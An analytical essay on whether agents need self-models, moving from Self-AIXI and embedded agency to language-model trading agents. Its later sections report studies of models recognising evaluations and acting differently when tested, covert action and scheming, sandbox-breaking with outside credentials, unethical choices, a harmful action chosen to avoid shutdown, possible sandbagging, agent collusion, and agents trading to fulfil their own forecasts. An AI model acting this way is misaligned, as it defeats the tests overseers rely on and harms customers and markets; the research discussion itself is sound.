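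The main example from Baltieri and colleagues works like a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again and the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets an unreliable report of which side is up. If reports are right 80% of the time, the first report of heads after a toss makes heads 80% likely. A second report of heads without a new toss raises this to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. A model of the environment alone needs infinitely many states to cover every case, because the agent might leave the coin alone forever. They then add an agent that always tosses again after leaving the coin alone once or twice. A joint model of this agent and its environment needs only finitely many states, because long runs of reports without a new toss never occur.

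Similarly, a fund that never sells more than 5% of a day's volume could predict its usual results without modeling what would happen if it sold half the day's volume in an hour. But the fund couldn't use such a model to decide whether to trade differently. The price taker that retrains every day has the same limitation.

### Agents that predict themselves

The most ambitious theories of self-prediction build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans over all possible sequences of actions.

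Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own behavior instead of planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the agent as keeping a weighted mixture of policies that might be its own, with more weight on those that predict its actions well. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted value, given how it expects to behave afterwards.

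For a program deciding whether to sell 10,000 shares now, the value of waiting depends on how well it will sell them later. Q-learning calculates that value as if every later choice will be the best one. A program like Self-AIXI would instead predict its later sales from its past behavior, including its mistakes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

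Self-AIXI uses a self-model in place of planning. It doesn't show that capable agents need a self-model, because AIXI plans without one. The case that self-prediction works as well as planning is weaker than it first appeared. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually behaves optimally relies on unjustified assumptions. The paper repairs the proof by making the agent sometimes act at random, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

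Self-AIXI keeps its self-model separate from its model of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, which include the agent and everyone else. If another trader seems to run similar software, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what that trader will do.

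This matters for programs with copies elsewhere in the market, as when several funds run the same strategy. Suppose two copies each have to sell the same stock. The table shows what one copy pays in market impact:

| This copy | Other copy sells slowly | Other copy sells fast |
|---|---|---|
| Sells slowly | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| Sells fast | $8,000 | $14,000 |

Selling fast is cheaper whatever the other copy does. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, counts only what an action causes, so it recommends selling fast. Both copies then pay $14,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would give the agent reason to expect the best outcome. For exact copies, this is selling slowly, because the other copy will do the same and both will pay $10,000.

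For programs that are similar but not identical, the answer depends on the probability q that they make the same choice. Selling slowly costs an average of $17,000 − $7,000q, and selling fast costs $8,000 + $6,000q, so selling slowly is cheaper only if q is above about 69%. The agent therefore needs to know how closely the other program resembles it, and a detailed self-model alone doesn't provide that. The same reasoning could let the insiders in Dou and colleagues' market hold back together without threatening to punish each other, at everyone else's expense.

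Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually behave nearly optimally given their beliefs. The proof requires each agent to give some weight to the true hypothesis from the start, a condition called a "grain of truth". This condition is difficult to meet when agents model each other, because the best strategy for agent A may be one that agent B never considered. If B adds it to its hypotheses, B's own best strategy may change to one that A never considered, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor satisfying this condition exists, but like AIXI it is a mathematical ideal.

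### An agent inside the world it models

The loop is part of a broader difficulty, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates with two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game that he affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never needs to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. Such a model would also have to include her own reasoning, and the world may contain copies of her.

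Like Alexei, a trading program receives data and sends orders through well-defined channels, but like Emmy, it acts in a world where others can predict or copy the reasoning behind its actions. It can trade well without a complete model of the market, just as a fund can estimate its average impact without knowing every other trader's plans.

Too much self-knowledge can make it harder to choose. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is already certain she will take the $5. The probability that she takes the $10 is then zero, so if she calculates her expected gain conditional on taking it, she has to divide zero by zero, which is undefined.

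Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that reliably makes the wrong choice. It looks for proofs of what it would gain from each bill, takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 is worth more to it, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It would take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true in formal logic, where an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement then has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

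An Almgren-Chriss program avoids these problems because it compares possible schedules without first predicting which one it will choose. A program that does predict its own orders could avoid dividing by zero by occasionally trading at random, which would give every order a nonzero probability. The repair to Self-AIXI likewise gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Does robust agency require a self?

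Some writers on AI forums argue more broadly that an agent can't cope reliably with a changing and hostile world unless it has a self. By this they mean an actively maintained boundary between the agent and its surroundings, not just stored information. Predators try to anticipate their prey, and fast traders try to anticipate slower ones, so an agent has to predict its opponents while staying hard to predict. Thinking also takes time and energy, and on this view the self directs that effort to the problems that matter. AI systems that must adapt over long periods would therefore tend to develop selves too.

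The example of the patient fund supports part of this argument, because knowing one's own rule can be valuable when others respond to that rule. But a program without this knowledge can still be hard to predict if it randomizes the size and timing of its orders. Its developers can decide how much computing power each task gets. A firm can also restart a failed program from a backup, so the program doesn't have to maintain itself as an animal does.

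Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. Suppose a fund judges its trading program only by the price it gets for each order, and other traders don't respond to the program's decision rule. Then the best possible program may contain an excellent model of its market impact and no information about how it makes decisions.

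## Language-model traders and what they know about their situation

A language model is trained on text about AI companies and the tests they run before anyone connects it to a brokerage account. An execution program that receives only prices and orders would have to infer its situation from that data. A language model may therefore have a lot of information about its situation and little about its effect on prices, which reverses the order that the strong claim predicts.

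### How much they trade

At the end of September 2026, the American broker Robinhood gave its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A customer can ask an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, for example, or to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). Customers approve each order by default, but according to *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (PYMNTS, 2026), they will soon be able to let an agent trade alone from a separate account. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade for its customers since June (The News International, *Your AI agent can now trade your money*, 2026).

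More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool. Roberts adds that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. That would average about 200 a day per account, so either some accounts are extremely active or the figure includes more than completed trades.

Large institutions are much more cautious. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England surveyed firms with the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, gives some of the results. About 80% of the firms use AI agents, but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expect agents to execute trades within a year. The firms described their own practices, and about 100 completed the whole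 survey, so 2% is roughly two firms. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own.

*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. The traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it agrees with the survey.

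The agents with the most freedom thus seem to place the smallest orders. Suppose $500 million of a stock changes hands each day and its daily volatility is 2%. Even if the square-root law holds for tiny orders, with Y = 0.5, a $200 purchase would move the price by about 0.0006% and cost the customer at most about a tenth of a cent. Such an agent is effectively a price taker and gains nothing by modeling its own impact. Many agents that share a model could still move prices together.

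Officials worry more about future systems than current ones. In *Monsters in the deep* (2024), the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall presented neural networks that choose and execute their own trades as a thought experiment, and said he was not seeing them in the market. He understood that firms used deep learning to find trading signals and then traded on them with more predictable programs. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

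### Do they allow for their own orders?

The closest evidence comes from simulated markets, where a single agent can be large relative to the market. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) put copies of a language model in a stock market based on a classic experiment with human traders. They tested 14 models, usually with 20 copies of one model in a market. Each copy started with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. An auction set one price in each of the 20 periods.

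With its starting cash, an agent could buy seven shares at that price, almost 9% of the shares in the market. It also had the information it would need to allow for the effect of its orders on the price. Before each decision, it received past prices and volumes, its completed trades and its current holdings. It then updated two text files, one for its plans and one for lessons from earlier periods.

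Prices often rose well above 14, and during these bubbles the agents wrote about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. An agent can do both without considering that its own purchases raise the price. When every trader is a copy of the same model, the momentum it chases comes entirely from copies of itself. Ouyang and Sui found that the bubbles shrank when instructions discouraged such habits and grew when instructions encouraged them, so an agent's strategy depended heavily on what its instructions emphasized.

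The agents' trades also matched their price forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do. This may not reflect good knowledge of their own decision rule, because each agent wrote its reasoning, forecasts and orders in a single response. A model can make its order consistent with a forecast it has just written without being able to predict how it would trade in other circumstances.

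An agent also earned 5 units for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. It forecast the current price and the prices two, five and ten periods ahead, so 63 of its forecasts fell within the 20 periods, worth up to 315 units in total. Accurate forecasts could therefore add a lot to an agent's earnings, since one that never traded would finish with about 414 units on average. An agent could make some of its forecasts come true by trading to move the price toward them, much like the forecasters that gain by influencing the outcome.

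An experimenter could test whether the agents use their trading records by giving one a false record while leaving the prices unchanged. If its forecasts and orders stayed the same, it would be ignoring its past trades. The examples published with EvoPathBench don't settle the question, since most came from markets where trades had no lasting impact.

### What tests of awareness measure

Trading firms have a practical reason to care whether a model can recognize a test. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' safety assurances, 凤凰网 reports. These assurances depend partly on tests, and a model that recognizes a test might behave differently in the market.

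The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Recognizing the possibility is not the same as concluding that it is true. And the figure alone can't show how well the model tells tests from real use, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. The table assumes that it suspects 96% of real tests, and shows how often its suspicion would be right for three invented rates of false alarm:

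| Real tasks that the model suspects of being tests | Suspicions that are right if half of all tasks are tests | Suspicions that are right if one task in 1,000 is a test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 52% | 0.1% |

Most tasks given to a widely used model are real. If the model acted every time it flagged a task as a possible test, it would often treat real customers as testers, even with a low false-alarm rate.

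Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and said that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. Help Net Security (November 2026) describes these results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The improvement could reflect better behavior or better recognition of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% and apparently voiced suspicion less often, so a low rate doesn't seem to require voiced suspicion. But counting voiced suspicions misses any that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

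In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied OpenAI models' awareness of being tested to see whether it changed their behavior. The models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested than when they weren't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement they saw after safety training.

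*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post that discusses a Google DeepMind experiment, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a scenario as artificial and behaved badly anyway. The researchers used another language model to sort Gemini's reasoning by how it interpreted the scenario. Gemini avoided the unethical choice when it suspected a trap, but when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, it could conclude that the unethical choice was the expected one. This comparison is weaker causal evidence than the OpenAI experiment, because a scenario that resembles a puzzle may also make the unethical choice more obvious.

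Some tests instead measure whether a model can report its internal state. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers inserted the internal activity pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Such reports can therefore depend on the model's internal state, but the test gives little evidence about whether a model explains its trades accurately. If a trading agent writes that it sold because of bad news, an auditor still has to check whether it would have sold without the news.

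### Where the awareness comes from

Text can teach a model facts about itself that change how it behaves. Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers, but when asked to respond as Pangolin, the models could answer in German. This worked only when the training contained many rewordings of the descriptions, and larger models did better. The experiment shows that reading is enough to produce such knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of a current model's awareness came from reading.

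Another likely source is practice on artificial tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on many problems graded by a program or another model, and a model can score higher by recognizing what the grader rewards. Schoen and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning increased OpenAI models' situational awareness even without training against scheming. This is the most direct evidence about training, but the increase could come from practice at recognizing tests or from a general improvement in reasoning.

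*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that training a model to satisfy people also teaches it what those people expect from it, and that this explains why models from different companies recognize tests. The similarity between these models is weak evidence for that explanation, because they were also trained on much of the same text.

Developers also train models to have a particular character. The post cites an experiment from *The Artificial Self* in which models rated different descriptions of themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred descriptions of itself as a mechanical process or a tool, while Claude models preferred a functional agent with coherent intentions. Earlier GPT models also preferred descriptions that went beyond a mechanism. General reading alone can't easily explain these differences, so later training probably shapes how a model describes itself. But a preferred description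 isn't necessarily accurate. The post suggests that OpenAI may have trained its models to play down their abilities, in which case GPT-5.2's answers would reflect its training more than what it knows.

In another experiment from the same paper, a model with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the identity in its instructions affected its choice about as much as changing the goal did. A trading firm writes its agent's instructions, so it may alter the agent's behavior by changing only the identity they describe.

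Of the four sources, feedback from the model's own actions matters most for the strong claim but has the least evidence. Ye's small network learned the effects of its actions from feedback, but it kept almost no readable record of having acted. The language models in EvoPathBench and in Ouyang and Sui's market could learn from their trades only through notes and trading histories, because trading didn't change the models. A better test would train two copies of a language model to trade, one in a market that reacts to its orders and one in a market that doesn't. If the first copy then recognized tests unrelated to trading more often than the second did, market impact would be a plausible cause. Without such a result, the other three sources seem enough to explain the awareness researchers have measured.

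### Language models as predictors of themselves

The forum post goes further and argues that capable language models will tend to develop self-models. It starts from games in which players have to consider what others think of them. For example, a chess player who has left a piece undefended might move quickly to avoid drawing attention to it if the opponent hasn't noticed. Language models face similar situations when they negotiate with people or try to meet their expectations, so a good model of other people has to include how those people see the AI.

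On this view, a language model predicts which continuation best fits the situation rather than pursuing a reward. Once software turns its words into actions, the model is predicting its own behavior. The post therefore defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. A trading agent's belief that it will sell 10,000 shares at three o'clock is an action if holding that belief leads to the sale. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as the belief that it will finish selling by four.

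Market impact exposes a problem with the definition of an action. Suppose the agent sells whenever it believes the price will fall, and sells enough to lower it. Then the belief "the price will fall" also makes itself true, although a falling price is a consequence, not an action. An appendix to the post deals with this by counting only the smallest set of beliefs through which the predictor's other beliefs affect the world. For the trader, those would be beliefs about its orders. To apply this solution, the agent must know that its belief affects the price only through its orders, so it needs something like an impact model.

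The post cites as evidence that Gemini still behaved unethically in about 25% of the cases where it thought it was being evaluated. It argues that an agent with fixed preferences would want the same outcomes in every setting, whereas a predictor would choose whatever fits the story. The contrast is less sharp than that, because an agent that cares only about real consequences could also behave differently in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Reinforcement learning also selects answers that earn rewards, even if they would be poor predictions of ordinary text, so it is doubtful that prediction fully describes a model after such training.

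The argument does suggest how an agent could learn its own decision rule without moving prices. Kyle's insider needs to consider how market makers expect it to trade, and a model that has learned to predict what people expect of it may find that easier. But it would have learned this from dealing with people, most of whom have nothing to do with markets. By the post's own account, the theory still lacks a full mathematical model and doesn't yet explain long-term goals that look unlikely at the start.

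### Do results carry over from the laboratory?

Experimenters who study people worry that their subjects behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. Goldstein argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents, because "they do not know the difference between the two", and for that reason considers the results of simulated markets quite credible.

The Q-learning programs in Goldstein's experiments with Dou and Ji take only the previous price and the asset's value as input, so the same table of learned values produces the same choices in a simulated market and a real one. The real market may still respond differently, and a program that keeps learning there will change its table, but any change in its behavior won't come from recognizing an experiment.

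A language model trader receives a lot of information about its situation, and how it interprets that information can change its behavior. Ouyang and Sui's market has practice rounds, a fixed number of periods, payments for accurate forecasts and a guaranteed buyout at the end. Most of these features are common in economics experiments, and a model that has read about earlier experiments may know that they tend to produce bubbles. Ouyang and Sui suggest that their agents behave like people because they learned from text that people wrote. A model that recognized the experiment and behaved as expected would produce similar results, but those results would be weaker evidence of how it trades in a real market.

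A language model that takes a simulated market for a game may manipulate prices more freely than it would with a customer's money, while one that suspects a safety test may hold back. A researcher who finds no collusion among language models in a simulation therefore can't assume that there would be none in a real market, and one who finds a lot may be overestimating the danger. Disguising the experiment would help, as would comparing the same model's trades in a simulation and in real customer accounts.

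The way a market responds to an agent's orders is also evidence about whether the market is real. Simulators that replay recorded prices don't respond at all, and others may respond too strongly or too weakly. An agent that knew roughly how much impact to expect could in principle notice the difference, so knowing its effects could help it understand its situation, as the strong claim requires. This is an inference from how simulators work, and researchers have not observed language models using this evidence. It would be very weak evidence for a small trader, whose impact is lost in ordinary price movements, and current models can already find much clearer clues in the text they receive.

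Hall recommended extensive training, potentially in sandbox environments, to make trading programs more predictable. Sandbox results are less reassuring for a model that can recognize a sandbox. Hall also wanted every trading program to have loss limits, human oversight and an off switch. A broker can apply loss limits to an agent's account whether or not the agent knows the money is real.
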